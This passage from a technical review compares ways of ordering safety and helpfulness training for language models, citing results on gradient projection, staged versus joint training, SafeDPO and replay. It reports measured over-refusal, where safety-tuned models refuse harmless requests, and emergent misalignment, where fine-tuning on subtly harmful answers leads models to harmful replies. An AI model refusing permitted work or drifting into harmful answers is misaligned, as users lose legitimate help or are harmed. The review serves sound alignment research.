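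Over-refusal also depends on the starting model. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), STAR-1 raised over-refusal on the XSTest benchmark from 1.6 to 36.4 per cent with the same DeepSeek model. With Qwen3, Lee and colleagues measured rates of 22.4, 10.8 and 6.8 per cent as model size rose from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

Over-refusal weakens the case for putting safety last. If no later stage can erase good refusals, no later stage can correct mistaken ones either.

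### Steering the update away from general abilities

A developer can also change the direction in which the safety stage moves the weights, instead of changing the data. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA). It estimates which directions affect general abilities and removes them from each safety update.

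The estimate uses two small reference sets, with 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. At regular intervals, the method computes the gradient of the loss on a batch from each set, $g_1$ and $g_2$. It then turns them into two perpendicular directions of length one:

$$u_1=\frac{g_1}{\|g_1\|},\qquad v_2=g_2-\langle g_2,u_1\rangle u_1,\qquad u_2=\frac{v_2}{\|v_2\|}.$$

If $v_2$ is nearly zero, the two gradients point the same way and the method keeps only $u_1$. The protected subspace consists of every combination of the remaining directions. For each safety gradient $g$, the method subtracts the part that lies in this subspace and updates the weights with what is left:

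$$\tilde g=g-\langle g,u_1\rangle u_1-\langle g,u_2\rangle u_2,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\tilde g.$$

Since $\tilde g$ is perpendicular to both reference gradients, a small step leaves both reference losses unchanged to first order. Among all directions with that property, this one lowers the safety loss fastest.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, a single reference gradient $(1,0)$ and a safety gradient $(-3,4)$. An ordinary step of size $\eta$ lowers the safety loss by about $25\eta$ and raises the reference loss by $3\eta$. The projected gradient is $(0,4)$, which lowers the safety loss by $16\eta$ and doesn't change the reference loss. If the safety gradient were $(3,4)$, an ordinary step would improve both losses, but OGPSA would still remove the first component. The projection in SAVeR² acts only when the two gradients conflict, so it would leave this gradient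 unchanged and improve both losses.

The guarantee holds only near the weights where the subspace was computed, and it doesn't cover the damage from curvature in the forgetting bound discussed earlier. Recomputing the subspace helps because the reference gradients change as the weights move, and the new gradients show where damage is building up. In one DPO experiment, accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, was 1.57 per cent without projection, 1.50 with a subspace computed once, and 3.35 with one recomputed every five steps.

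In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 10,000 safety examples, first with SFT and then with DPO. The last column shows the same pipeline with 10,000 general examples mixed in and no projection.

| Measure (higher is better, %) | Before | SFT then DPO | With OGPSA | With general data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, harmful requests refused | 65.50 | 92.50 | 90.50 | 87.50 |
| WildChat, toxic requests refused | 16.00 | 65.80 | 63.60 | 35.20 |
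| Stereotype questions refused | 96.74 | 99.62 | 100.00 | 99.04 |
| StrongReject, resistance to jailbreaks | 44.83 | 95.53 | 97.14 | 73.16 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 64.33 | 51.94 | 63.96 | 56.93 |
| SimpleQA, short facts | 3.33 | 0.53 | 3.03 | 3.49 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 73.50 | 72.14 | 70.64 | 70.86 |

OGPSA restored nearly all of the lost instruction-following with little change in safety, which is impressive given that it removes at most two directions from a space of about seven billion. It slightly lowered the MMLU score. The tradeoff was worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. IFEval recovered from 43.3 to 57.7 per cent, still well short of the original 67.3, and refusals of toxic WildChat requests dropped from 59.4 to 45.8 per cent.

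The paper's summary score overweights the SimpleQA gain. The score averages the relative change on ten benchmarks, and OGPSA raises it from 33.98 to 42.74 per cent for the Qwen model. About 7.5 points of that 8.8-point increase come from SimpleQA, where 2.5 more correct answers per hundred count as a 75 per cent improvement.

It isn't clear that OGPSA preserved knowledge, either. In a separate SFT experiment, using only school mathematics as reference examples raised SimpleQA accuracy from 0.79 to 3.44 per cent. Those examples contain none of the facts tested, so the projection may mostly have kept the model from declining to answer. Sun, Zhang and colleagues used only the harmful half of XSTest, so their safety scores can't show over-refusal.

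The extra gradients lengthened an SFT run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Mixing in general data took 4 hours 5 minutes. Safety data made up half of the examples in that mixture but only about 16 per cent of its tokens, because the general examples were much longer. This could explain why mixing weakened safety so much.

### Is it the position or the data?

Most of these studies don't show how much of the loss comes from putting safety last, because they include no run with the same safety examples at another point in training. Huang and colleagues could have added such a run with little compute. The developers of s1.1-32B made it by SFT on about 1,000 reasoning examples, and the DirectRefusal stage took ten minutes on eight GPUs. Training the original Qwen model on the reasoning and safety examples together would have shown whether reasoning accuracy still fell to around 32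 per cent or stayed near 63.

Some of the loss clearly comes from the data. Xie and colleagues kept the safety stage last and recovered 30 points by rewriting DirectRefusal. Over-refusal can also arise wherever safety training is placed if the examples don't show where refusing should stop, as in the lock-picking example. But position also matters. In the MORA comparison, both orders used the same data, and helpfulness ended lower when safety came last.

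Zhao and colleagues come closest to separating the two. They trained a safety-tuned LLaMA-7B on a mixture of question answering, general instructions, and safe and unsafe examples. In one run they added a safety session afterward, and in another they put the same number of safe examples into the mixture instead. Task skill is the F1 score on question answering, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

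| Unsafe material | Unsafe score: no extra safety data / later session / mixed in | Task skill: no extra safety data / later session / mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | 0.57 / 0.01 / 0.41 | 82.4 / 75.7 / 79.3 |
| Toxic | 0.45 / 0.05 / 0.43 | 76.6 / 68.1 / 76.2 |
| Both | 0.53 / 0.02 / 0.46 | 80.7 / 71.7 / 77.9 |

Safety training in a later session lowered task skill by 6.7 to 9.0 points, while mixing in the same amount of safety data lowered it by 0.4 to 3.1. On this evidence, the timing of the safety data accounts for more than half of the loss. However, mixing barely reduced the unsafe behaviour. The mixture also contained unsafe examples that directly contradicted the safe ones, a problem that a developer with clean data wouldn't have.

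The later session removed unsafe material more thoroughly than task skill, but only under certain conditions. The smallest of the four models Zhao and colleagues tested, a version of GPT-2, lost both at similar rates. LLaMA-7B did too when the safe examples concerned a different kind of harm from the unsafe ones. For example, a final stage on toxicity would probably damage task skill about as much as it reduced bias.

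## Does training on both at once give a better trade-off?

The evidence does not show that training on safety and helpfulness at once generally beats training on them in stages. Joint training has its largest advantage in a comparison of SFT with DPO that doesn't measure safety separately. In experiments on agents, training on both at once did no better than training on safety first or helpfulness first.

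In the ideal case described earlier, joint and staged training produce the same model, so any advantage has to come from what that case leaves out, such as forgetting and limited data.

"Training on both at once" can also mean either mixing examples that each serve one objective or giving every answer a single score that combines the two. Suppose one answer is helpful but unsafe and another is safe but useless. In a mixture, this pair could appear twice with opposite labels. The two DPO losses then add up to $-\log\sigma(\beta h)-\log\sigma(-\beta h)$, where $h$ is the change in the log-odds between the two answers relative to the reference model. This sum is lowest at $h=0$, so training on the pair pushes the model to keep the reference model's balance between them. With a combined score, the answers might tie, and the developer would drop the pair from the dataset. The model then learns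 mainly from pairs in which one answer is clearly better overall.

### Alternating between SFT and DPO

Fernando and colleagues tested their two alternating algorithms, ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT, on Llama 3 8B. They used 24,000 GPT-4 answers to everyday instructions for SFT and 6,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF for DPO. One baseline ran SFT and DPO in sequence, and another, called Mix, computed both losses at every step and minimised their weighted sum.

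Each method was tested at three balances between SFT and DPO. The sequential runs divided four passes between the two datasets, and the joint runs used a DPO weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo chose the model's answer over the human-preferred answer in the HH-RLHF test data.

| Method | Win rate at 25 / 50 / 75% DPO (%) | MMLU at 25 / 50 / 75% DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
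| Sequential | 57.2 / 65.6 / 59.4 | 73.2 / 72.8 / 72.7 |
| Mix | 81.9 / 84.2 / 88.4 | 73.5 / 73.4 / 72.3 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3 / 85.8 / 87.3 | 74.7 / 72.7 / 75.5 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6 / 86.1 / 83.8 | 72.4 / 73.4 / 74.2 |

Every joint run beat the best sequential run by at least 16 points on win rate, with at most a trivial loss on MMLU. Each method has three models with different balances, so this comparison can test the claim about a better trade-off. The MMLU scores add little support, and joint training was slightly worse than sequential training at three of the nine settings, although the paper describes ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT as consistently better.

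The differences among the joint methods are mostly small. Nearly all of the win rates are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the test used 640 prompts. The standard error of the gap between two joint methods would then be about 2 points.

It is less clear what the sequential models lost. Fernando and colleagues seem to have run SFT first here, since their reference model had been trained on the GPT-4 answers, as it is when they use that order. If so, the sequential models trained on preference data last, so forgetting that data can't explain their low win rates. They may instead have forgotten how to answer like GPT-4. Asked what goes in a tackle box, one sequential model began, "Lures for fish. And stuff. Hooks. And maybe a worm." The jointly trained models gave fuller lists, in the style of the SFT data.

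A model trained only with SFT would help to settle this, but the comparison doesn't include one. If its win rate were also about 87 per cent, the joint runs would have preserved what the models learned from SFT without gaining anything visible from the preference data. That would still be an advantage over the sequential runs, but not the same as achieving two objectives at once.

These results don't measure safety separately. HH-RLHF contains harmlessness pairs, but a single win rate over its prompts doesn't distinguish safer answers from more helpful ones. A developer whose last stage is safety training by DPO might see a similar loss of answer quality, but the experiment didn't test this.

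Fernando and colleagues also gave the joint runs an advantage by letting them stop once they reached a target set by an earlier ALRIGHT run, whereas the sequential runs always completed their passes. As in the one-weight example earlier, stopping the second stage sooner might have preserved more of the first stage's effect.

With a smaller model, Pythia-1B, they also ran DPO first. The sequential models favoured the SFT objective even after five passes of DPO and only one of SFT, while ALRIGHT's models were spread more evenly between the two objectives. MAXRIGHT came closest to the lowest achievable value of both losses. However, when it compared the losses only once every 1,000 steps, about one pass through either dataset, it swung between the objectives and missed the intended balance.

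#### The cost of computing both losses

On Llama 3 8B, Mix took up to 58 per cent longer than sequential training and raised GPU utilisation by up to 7 per cent. ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT added little to training time or GPU utilisation, and generally performed as well as Mix.

This drawback comes from combining two different losses, not from training on safety and helpfulness together. If the safety and helpfulness examples are both DPO pairs, a developer can put them in the same batch and compute one loss as usual.

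### Both orders and a combined run in agents

The first version of *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026), from March, covered three models. On average, 94 per cent of the gain from safety training remained after a helpfulness stage at $\beta=0.1$, and 90 per cent at the weaker penalty of $\beta=0.05$. The August revision added a fourth model, NeMo 12B, and reported 84 per cent at both settings. The new model explains only part of the drop, because the revised averages without it would be about 91 and 85 per cent.

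The experiments use 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the agent's tools. Each run used half of the tasks for training and the other half for testing. In one task, the user asks for a larger dose of metformin for a patient but doesn't say how much. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose, entered it in the records, and scored 1 out of 3 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked the user to confirm the new dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

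The table averages the revised scores over the four models and two graders.

| Training | Helpfulness, $\beta=0.05$ | Safety, $\beta=0.05$ | Helpfulness, $\beta=0.1$ | Safety, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting models) | 2.22 | 1.35 | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness only | 2.21 | 1.48 | 2.21 | 1.46 |
| Safety only | 1.48 | 2.39 | 1.69 | 2.18 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 | 2.24 | 1.83 | 2.05 |
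| Helpfulness, then safety | 1.58 | 2.13 | 1.70 | 2.12 |
| Combined | 1.67 | 2.13 | 1.71 | 1.97 |

For safety at $\beta=0.05$, the persistence formula from earlier gives

$$\frac{2.24-1.48}{2.39-1.48}\approx 0.84.$$

Plaut reports average helpfulness persistence of 11 per cent at $\beta=0.05$ and 4 per cent at $\beta=0.1$, but these figures are very uncertain. With larger LoRA matrices, helpfulness persistence was 17 and −16 per cent, while safety persistence was 80 and 92 per cent.

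#### How strong was the helpfulness training?

Helpfulness training alone did not make these models more helpful on average. Their mean score was 2.22 before and 2.21 after, and Llama's fell from 2.26 to 1.95 at $\beta=0.05$. The starting models already tended to act at the first opportunity, so they may have had little left to gain from this training.

That changes what the persistence figures mean. The helpfulness stage produced hardly any gain, so a persistence of 11 per cent does not mean that safety training erased a large one. The safety stage mostly lowered the helpfulness that the models had at the start. Similarly, safety may have survived because the later stage pushed only weakly against it.

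The helpfulness stage did raise helpfulness after safety training, by about 0.14 points at both settings. Plaut also points out that the DPO penalty can't by itself explain why safety persisted, because the safety stage had the same penalty and changed the models much more. Even so, a helpfulness stage that could clearly improve the starting models would be a better test of whether safety persists.

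#### Did the combined run find a better balance?

Training on both at once gave no clearly better trade-off. Plaut fitted a straight line to the changes in safety and helpfulness across all the designs. The line accounted for 77 per cent of the variation ($R^2=0.77$), and the combined runs fell near it. The remaining 23 per cent could include a small advantage for combined training, but the averages in the table show no sign of one. At $\beta=0.05$, the combined models were slightly more helpful than the safety-first models and slightly less safe. At $\beta=0.1$, they were worse on both scores.

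The training data contained better strategies than the trained models used. GPT-5 averaged about 2.6 for helpfulness and 2.5 for safety on these tasks, well beyond any of the trained models.

Plaut suggests that each model may have a fixed level of capability, which post-training only redirects. The training method could also explain the result, because the transcripts came from 27 language models and DPO can lower its loss by making a bad transcript less likely without teaching a small model to produce a good one.

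The combined run also had far less data, but more data did not obviously help. With the larger of the two combined datasets, which used GPT-5 mini's grades, the combined models scored 1.51 for helpfulness and 2.32 for safety at $\beta=0.1$, compared with 1.89 and 2.36 for the corresponding safety-first models. With the smaller dataset, the combined models were more helpful and less safe than the safety-first models, perhaps because training had changed them less.

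The comparison is also limited because the combined run did not mix the safety pairs with the helpfulness pairs that the sequential runs used. The result is therefore evidence against one form of joint training, but not against interleaving the same examples.

### The best case for stages

Wachi and colleagues provide the strongest experimental case for training in stages. They compared their staged method, SACPO, with Safe RLHF, a joint method that Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. Safe RLHF trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score safety, then uses RL to optimise both scores. It automatically adjusts the weight on safety during the RL run, aiming to increase helpfulness while keeping the average safety score above a minimum.

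Both methods started from the same version of Alpaca-7B, a model that gave harmless and harmful answers. SACPO used the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, in which people had ranked each pair of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 then compared the trained models with the starting model, judging helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 prompts designed to elicit unsafe answers.

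When Wachi and colleagues used DPO for helpfulness and then DPO for safety, the second stage greatly improved safety and slightly lowered helpfulness. These models did better than the Safe RLHF models on both measures, even though two of the three Safe RLHF models had more or better data. Wachi and colleagues also repeated the safety stage at several strengths and obtained a range of models near a Pareto front.

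Using separate prompts to measure safety and helpfulness was sensible. In early tests that used dangerous prompts for both, GPT-4 rated safety-trained models as more helpful than the researchers thought they were. A model that refuses everything could get too high a helpfulness score on such a test.

The comparison still can't show that training in stages is better than joint training, because the two methods also used different algorithms. SACPO used DPO, while Safe RLHF used RL with learned scoring models and a changing safety weight. In theory, both would have reached the same model if they had worked perfectly with the same safety weight. Safe RLHF's worse results could therefore come from less accurate scores or less stable training. Joint versions of DPO existed at the time and would have been closer comparisons, but the main experiments did not include them.

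Even within the staged design, results depended heavily on the algorithm. KTO learns from individual answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs. When Wachi and colleagues replaced DPO with KTO in the safety stage, the models became significantly worse, although KTO worked well in the helpfulness stage. A developer who tried only that version might have wrongly concluded that staged training doesn't work.

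The tests were also fairly small. With 83 prompts, a win rate of 80 per cent has a standard error of about 4.4 points. Large differences from Safe RLHF would still be detectable, but small differences between the staged models could easily be noise.

Separate stages do have a practical advantage. A developer can keep the helpfulness-trained model and repeat only the safety stage until the balance is right. Joint training normally requires a complete run each time the developer changes the weight on safety.

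### Putting both objectives into one loss

SafeDPO trains for both objectives in a single DPO stage by changing the preference labels. Its data are ordinary preference pairs with an extra label that records whether each answer is safe (*Suan*, 2026). If the preferred answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, SafeDPO swaps them (*BSO*, 2026).

In the lock-picking example from earlier, only complying is unsafe, so the pairs would become:

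| Pair | More helpful answer | SafeDPO's preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Comply or refuse | Comply | Refuse |
| Comply or partly help | Comply | Partly help |
| Partly help or refuse | Partly help | Partly help |

The model learns to rank partial help first, refusal second and compliance last. The third pair is important for avoiding over-refusal because it teaches the model to prefer a safe, useful answer to a refusal.

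SafeDPO also adds a margin, $\Delta$, to pairs that contain one safe and one unsafe answer. If the loss on such a pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta h-\Delta)$, its gradient is scaled by $1-\sigma(\beta h-\Delta)$. At the first step, when $h=0$, this factor is 0.5 without a margin and about 0.88 with $\Delta=2$. The margin therefore gives safety more weight without adding examples. *BSO* notes that the margin is heuristic and doesn't follow from the objective SafeDPO is meant to optimise.

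The swapping rule ranks any safe answer, however useless, above a very useful one that is slightly risky, because the label can't show how serious the risk is. That may suit requests for help with weapons, but not the agent tasks, where doing nothing about a fire could also be dangerous.

*BSO* counts SACPO's several stages as a drawback compared with methods like SafeDPO. That is a reasonable point about convenience, but it doesn't show that the single-stage model has a better trade-off. A developer could use the same swapped pairs in a safety stage after helpfulness training. If that worked as well, any benefit would come from the labels rather than from training on both objectives at once. MORA gives some reason to suspect this, since it improved both safety and helpfulness in staged training by merging harmful requests with harmless ones.

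Simple mixing can also make a model favour helpfulness too much, which the single-stage method in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* is meant to correct. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the separate safety session was a better choice than the mixture for someone who cared mainly about safety.

### Joint rewards for search agents

*SafeSearch* uses RL to train search agents on a shuffled mixture of factual questions and harmful requests. For a factual question, the reward depends mainly on whether the answer is correct. For a harmful request, another language model judges the answer. An unsafe answer gets a penalty, while a safe one gets a reward between 1 and 4 depending on how helpful it is. An agent can get a higher reward by offering a safe alternative or explaining the law than by just refusing.

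This reward combines safety and helpfulness on the harmful requests, and training also mixes those requests with ordinary questions. These choices are separate, so a developer could use the same reward in a final safety stage, or mix harmful requests with factual questions and reward only refusals on the harmful ones.

The agent also gets a small reward for each safe search query and a penalty for each unsafe one, with later queries counting less. A reward on the final answer alone gives little information about which search caused the problem. For example, an agent might look up the legal consequences of kidnapping, find pages that describe how people did it, and include those details in its answer.

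*SafeSearch* reports that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters produced over 90 per cent fewer harmful outputs across three sets of harmful requests. Its accuracy on factual questions was comparable to that of an agent trained only for accuracy. This is good evidence that joint RL can make an agent much safer without a large loss of accuracy.

The case against a separate safety stage is weaker. *SafeSearch* justifies mixing by citing the safety tax that Huang and colleagues found, but their safety stage used SFT, and much of the loss in reasoning ability came from the DirectRefusal examples. A final RL stage with SafeSearch's richer reward might cause a much smaller loss. The comparison with an agent trained only for accuracy doesn't test this, because that agent had no safety training. Mixing also did no better than separate stages in Zhu and colleagues' RL experiments on reasoning.

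PKU-SafeRLHF would suit a direct test with DPO because it ranks each pair of responses on both objectives. One helpfulness stage followed by safety stages at five strengths would take six runs, and the reverse order would take another six. Mixed training at five proportions would add five more. Repeating everything with three random seeds would bring the total to 51 runs. Each of Plaut's runs took roughly 20 GPU-hours, including evaluation, so at that rate the whole test would need about 1,000 GPU-hours.

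## How much interleaved data prevents forgetting?

Interleaving a few per cent of suitable data can prevent most of the damage from a later training stage, but no single percentage works for every run. In one set of experiments, mixing in 5 per cent randomly chosen data prevented on average more than four-fifths of the harmful behaviour the later stage would have caused, while 1 per cent prevented less than half.

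Replay is a compromise between separate stages and full mixing, usually meant to preserve a model's safety training during a later, harmless capability stage. The experiments below resemble this case but don't match it exactly, so the amounts of interleaved data they used are only rough guides.

### Returning to the safety data afterwards

Ung and colleagues trained some of their models on a safety task, then on a capability task, and then on the safety task again for 100 steps, using between 1 and 100 per cent of the original safety data. Using 5 per cent nearly restored the original safety score with a small loss of capability, and larger shares added little.

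For two of the three safety tasks, 5 per cent is only about 112 examples. With 128 examples in each batch, 100 steps would use each of them more than 100 times. The result therefore shows that a few distinct examples are enough if the model trains on them many times. In a second test, which varied the amount of training and made all the safety data available, 5 steps (640 examples) worked roughly as well as 100. These tests don't show whether 5 steps on 112 examples would also work.

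This repairs forgetting rather than preventing it, because the model loses its safety training during the capability stage and then regains it. The same 112 examples might do less if a developer interleaved them with the capability data, because the other batches would keep weakening their effect.

The quick recovery also doesn't show that the model retained anything from the first safety stage, because no model that had skipped that stage was trained on the same small amount of data.

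### Adding safety examples to instruction data

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of different amounts of safety data in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They mixed between 100 and 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 everyday instructions and trained LLaMA 7B on the result. The model had no earlier safety training, so they measured how much mixed-in safety data it takes to teach refusals, not how much it takes to preserve them.

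When the training mixture contained no safety examples, 44 of the first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harm scores began to fall with 100 safety examples, or 0.5 per cent of the mixture. Bianchi and colleagues judged that 500 to 1,000 examples (2.4 to 4.8 per cent) were enough to reduce harm substantially. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B behaved similarly.

Adding 2,000 safety examples changed scores on three standard benchmarks of general ability by no more than half a point. But the model then gave over-cautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded harmful, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

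With 50 prompts, a rate near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the curve shows only roughly where over-refusal becomes serious. That threshold probably also depends on what the examples contain. Most of the safety answers here were refusals of questions people had asked to try to provoke a model into misbehaving. A model trained on them gets a lot of practice at refusing but little at recognising harmless requests that sound bad.

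### Adding harmless prompts to a safety stage

A developer can supply that practice by interleaving in the other direction, with harmless prompts in a safety stage. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tried this with two Llama 3 chat models. They built the safety data from each model's own mistakes:

1. sample 64 responses to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests with role-play or similar framing;
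2. have three safety classifiers vote on every response;
3. keep the prompts that drew both safe and harmful responses, which left 2,388 for the 8-billion-parameter model;
4. pair each prompt with one of the model's own safe responses for SFT.

One run used the half of these prompts that had most often drawn harmful responses, and another used a random half. The mixed runs alternated the same safety examples with harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, paired with the model's compliant answers. The middle column below covers two test sets of such harmless prompts.

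| Model and training | Successful WildJailbreak attacks (%) | Refused, harmless but attack-like (%) | Refused, plain harmless (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before | 11.5 | 22.4 / 20.2 | 4.5 |
| 8B, hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 / 80.4 | 32.0 |
| 8B, hardest half, mixed 1:1 | 5.1 | 49.0 / 51.2 | 14.3 |
| 8B, random half | 3.1 | 78.6 / 74.3 | 35.7 |
| 8B, random half, mixed 1:1 | 7.9 | 30.0 / 39.8 | 16.7 |
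| 3B, before | 20.1 | 14.3 / 21.8 | 5.1 |
| 3B, hardest half | 1.1 | 90.0 / 94.1 | 55.1 |
| 3B, hardest half, mixed 1:1 | 3.4 | 66.2 / 72.5 | 19.0 |
| 3B, random half | 0.9 | 91.4 / 92.3 | 43.5 |
| 3B, random half, mixed 1:1 | 6.8 | 52.4 / 54.5 | 13.7 |

On the 8B model, mixing cut refusals of harmless prompts that resemble attacks from 74–84 per cent to 30–51 per cent. But the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 2.1 to 5.1 per cent with the hardest half and from 3.1 to 7.9 per cent with the random half. The safety examples and their order were the same with and without mixing, so the harmless examples must have caused the difference, although they also doubled the length of training.

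Even at 1:1, the models refused many more harmless prompts than they had before the safety stage. The safety benefit was also less consistent than Gupta and colleagues suggest. They describe results on all three safety tests as well below the starting level, but on WildGuardMix the 8B model's attack success was 3.2 per cent before training, 2.9 after the mixed run on the hardest half, and 4.4 after the mixed run on the random half.

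They recommend the hardest prompts because mixed runs that use them have fewer successful attacks. But those models also refuse harmless prompts that resemble attacks more often, by 11 to 19 points. Choosing hard prompts may therefore just make the model more cautious. Testing ratios such as 2:1 and 1:2 would show whether hard prompts give a better trade-off, but the experiment used only 1:1.

### Interleaving against a harmful dataset

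Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested several amounts of interleaved data during a harsher later stage. They trained Qwen2.5 chat models on 5,400 subtly harmful answers from a single field, such as bad medical advice or code with hidden security flaws. Training like this can cause emergent misalignment, where the model starts giving harmful answers to unrelated everyday questions.

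The interleaved data were answers to harmless requests from the benign part of the WildGuardMix safety dataset. A dose of 5 per cent added 270 examples. The table averages the results over the fields of code, law, medicine and security. "Selected" data are explained below the table.

| Added data | 7B, random: misaligned (%) | 7B, random: incoherent (%) | 7B, selected: misaligned (%) | 7B, selected: incoherent (%) | 32B, random: misaligned (%) |
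|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 18.8 | 18.1 | 30.3 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 12.1 | 9.6 | 11.9 | 20.9 |
| 5% | 2.2 | 18.5 | 1.0 | 13.4 | 5.2 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 29.6 | 0.5 | 12.8 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 26.4 | 0.2 | 13.4 | 1.0 |

Most of the benefit comes with 5 per cent interleaved data, but the effect varied between training sets. On the 32B model, 5 per cent left 0.8 per cent of answers misaligned after training on code and 11.3 per cent after training on medical advice.

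With the 7B model, large amounts of random data made the answers less coherent. Kaczér and colleagues count an answer as misaligned only if it is reasonably coherent, so a model that starts to ramble can look better aligned. The selected data reduced misalignment without making the answers less coherent, so incoherence does not explain its protective effect.

They selected examples by comparing an aligned model with several deliberately misaligned ones. For each candidate answer, let $L_{\text{al}}$ be the aligned model's average loss per token and $L_{\text{mis}}$ the average of the misaligned models' losses. The score is

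$$s=\frac{L_{\text{mis}}-L_{\text{al}}}{L_{\text{al}}+\varepsilon},$$

where the small constant $\varepsilon$ stops answers with very low losses from dominating. If the losses are 1.8 and 1.2, the score is about 0.5. A high score marks an answer that a misaligned model finds unlikely, so training on it should resist the drift. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the model's ordinary answers less coherent, so the final version leaves them out.

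Selection mattered less for the larger model. Randomly chosen data did not make the 32B model less coherent at any dose, and at the 5 per cent dose, selection lowered misalignment only from 5.2 to 4.5 per cent. These scores come from single runs, so a gap that small could be noise.

#### Compared with other protections

Interleaving had one clear advantage over the alternatives in that the model could still learn its new task. A KL penalty cut the 7B model's misalignment to 1.6 per cent and kept nearly all of its answers coherent. But when the task was arithmetic with the operators' meanings swapped, the penalised model scored 0 or 1 per cent, compared with 30 to 38 per cent after ordinary SFT and 29 to 38 per cent with random interleaving at 5 per cent. Swapped arithmetic is an extreme test, however, and the KL penalty didn't hurt performance on questions in Faroese, a language the model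 had probably seen little of.

Another method adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal activations during training, so that training shifts the weights less in that direction. It cut misalignment to about 0.8 per cent. But when a 3-billion-parameter model learned mathematics by RL, the same method at the same strength lowered accuracy from 66 per cent before training to 38 per cent. Both ordinary RL and RL with 5 per cent interleaved SFT data raised it to 91 per cent.

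### Removing examples instead of adding them

A developer might be able to avoid replay by leaving out the task examples that do the most damage. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) choose examples by gradient length, which measures how strongly one example would change the model. Within each batch, they discard examples with unusually high or low losses, then keep the 20% of the batch whose gradient lengths are closest to the median. The method requires no safety data.

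Three chat models each went through four stages of training, first on general instructions, then on mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models answered unsafely, averaged over the four stages and three random seeds.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All task data | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
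| Random selection | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| KL penalty | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| Gradients near the median | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |
| Shortest gradients | 8.4 | 13.3 | 3.0 |

Training on fewer examples should itself reduce forgetting, so the comparison with random selection is important. Choosing examples by gradient protected safety much better than choosing them at random on all three models. Task performance stayed within a tenth of a point of ordinary training on Llama and improved on the two Qwen models. Using only the examples with the smallest gradients protected safety further but lowered task performance by another 0.8 to 1.9 points.

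The KL penalty, which covers only the task prompts, barely helped here, although it worked well for Kaczér and colleagues. A difference in the penalty's strength may partly explain the conflicting results, since a weaker penalty would interfere less with learning but also protect less.

The examples with the largest gradients were mostly short-answer tasks. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for examples with gradients near the median. The chat model usually writes longer answers, so it gave these short ones very low probability. The damaging examples were therefore unusual more in format than in subject. This fits the earlier finding that abruptly changing how a model opens its answers can weaken refusals.

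Filtering can't guarantee safety, though. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), attack success exceeded 52 per cent even after training on the 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. The choice of examples affected how much safety the models lost, but ordinary drift during training was enough to cause a large loss.

The direction of a gradient may matter as well as its length. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes earlier work in which 100 harmless examples with gradients similar to those of harmful ones raised attack success above 70 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for 100 chosen at random. *DataShield* (2026) ranks examples by how far they shift the model's internal activations towards compliance, without using gradients.

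Bach and colleagues report that gradient-based selection adds 51 per cent to the computation. Interleaving 5 per cent of extra data adds about 5 per cent. Their comparison doesn't include a run with replayed safety examples, so it doesn't show whether gradient-based selection protects better than replay would.

### Why a percentage doesn't transfer

The one-weight example from earlier shows why stage length matters. The safety loss is $2x^2$, the helpfulness loss is $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$, and a completed safety stage leaves $x=0$. If safety examples make up a share $p$ of the next stage, the average gradient is $(1+3p)x-(1-p)$, and a long run settles at

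$$x=\frac{1-p}{1+3p}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, average updates give these safety losses:

| Share of safety examples | After 50 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.31 | 1.97 |
| 5% | 0.26 | 1.36 |
| 20% | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The long stage causes more forgetting with 20 per cent replay than the short stage does with none. Raising the learning rate also increases forgetting, and at a rate of 0.1, 50 steps without replay give a loss of 1.98. Ung and colleagues found the same effect when they raised the learning rate in the second stage. An amount of replay that is enough for a short run at a low learning rate may therefore be too little for a longer run or a higher rate.

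In this example the two objectives conflict directly, so mixing in a small amount of data has little effect. A large network can often satisfy both objectives, which is probably why 5 per cent interleaved data worked so well for Kaczér and colleagues. How much replay a developer needs depends partly on how far the model can satisfy both, and the developer can't work that out from the size of the dataset.

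#### Coverage of harm types

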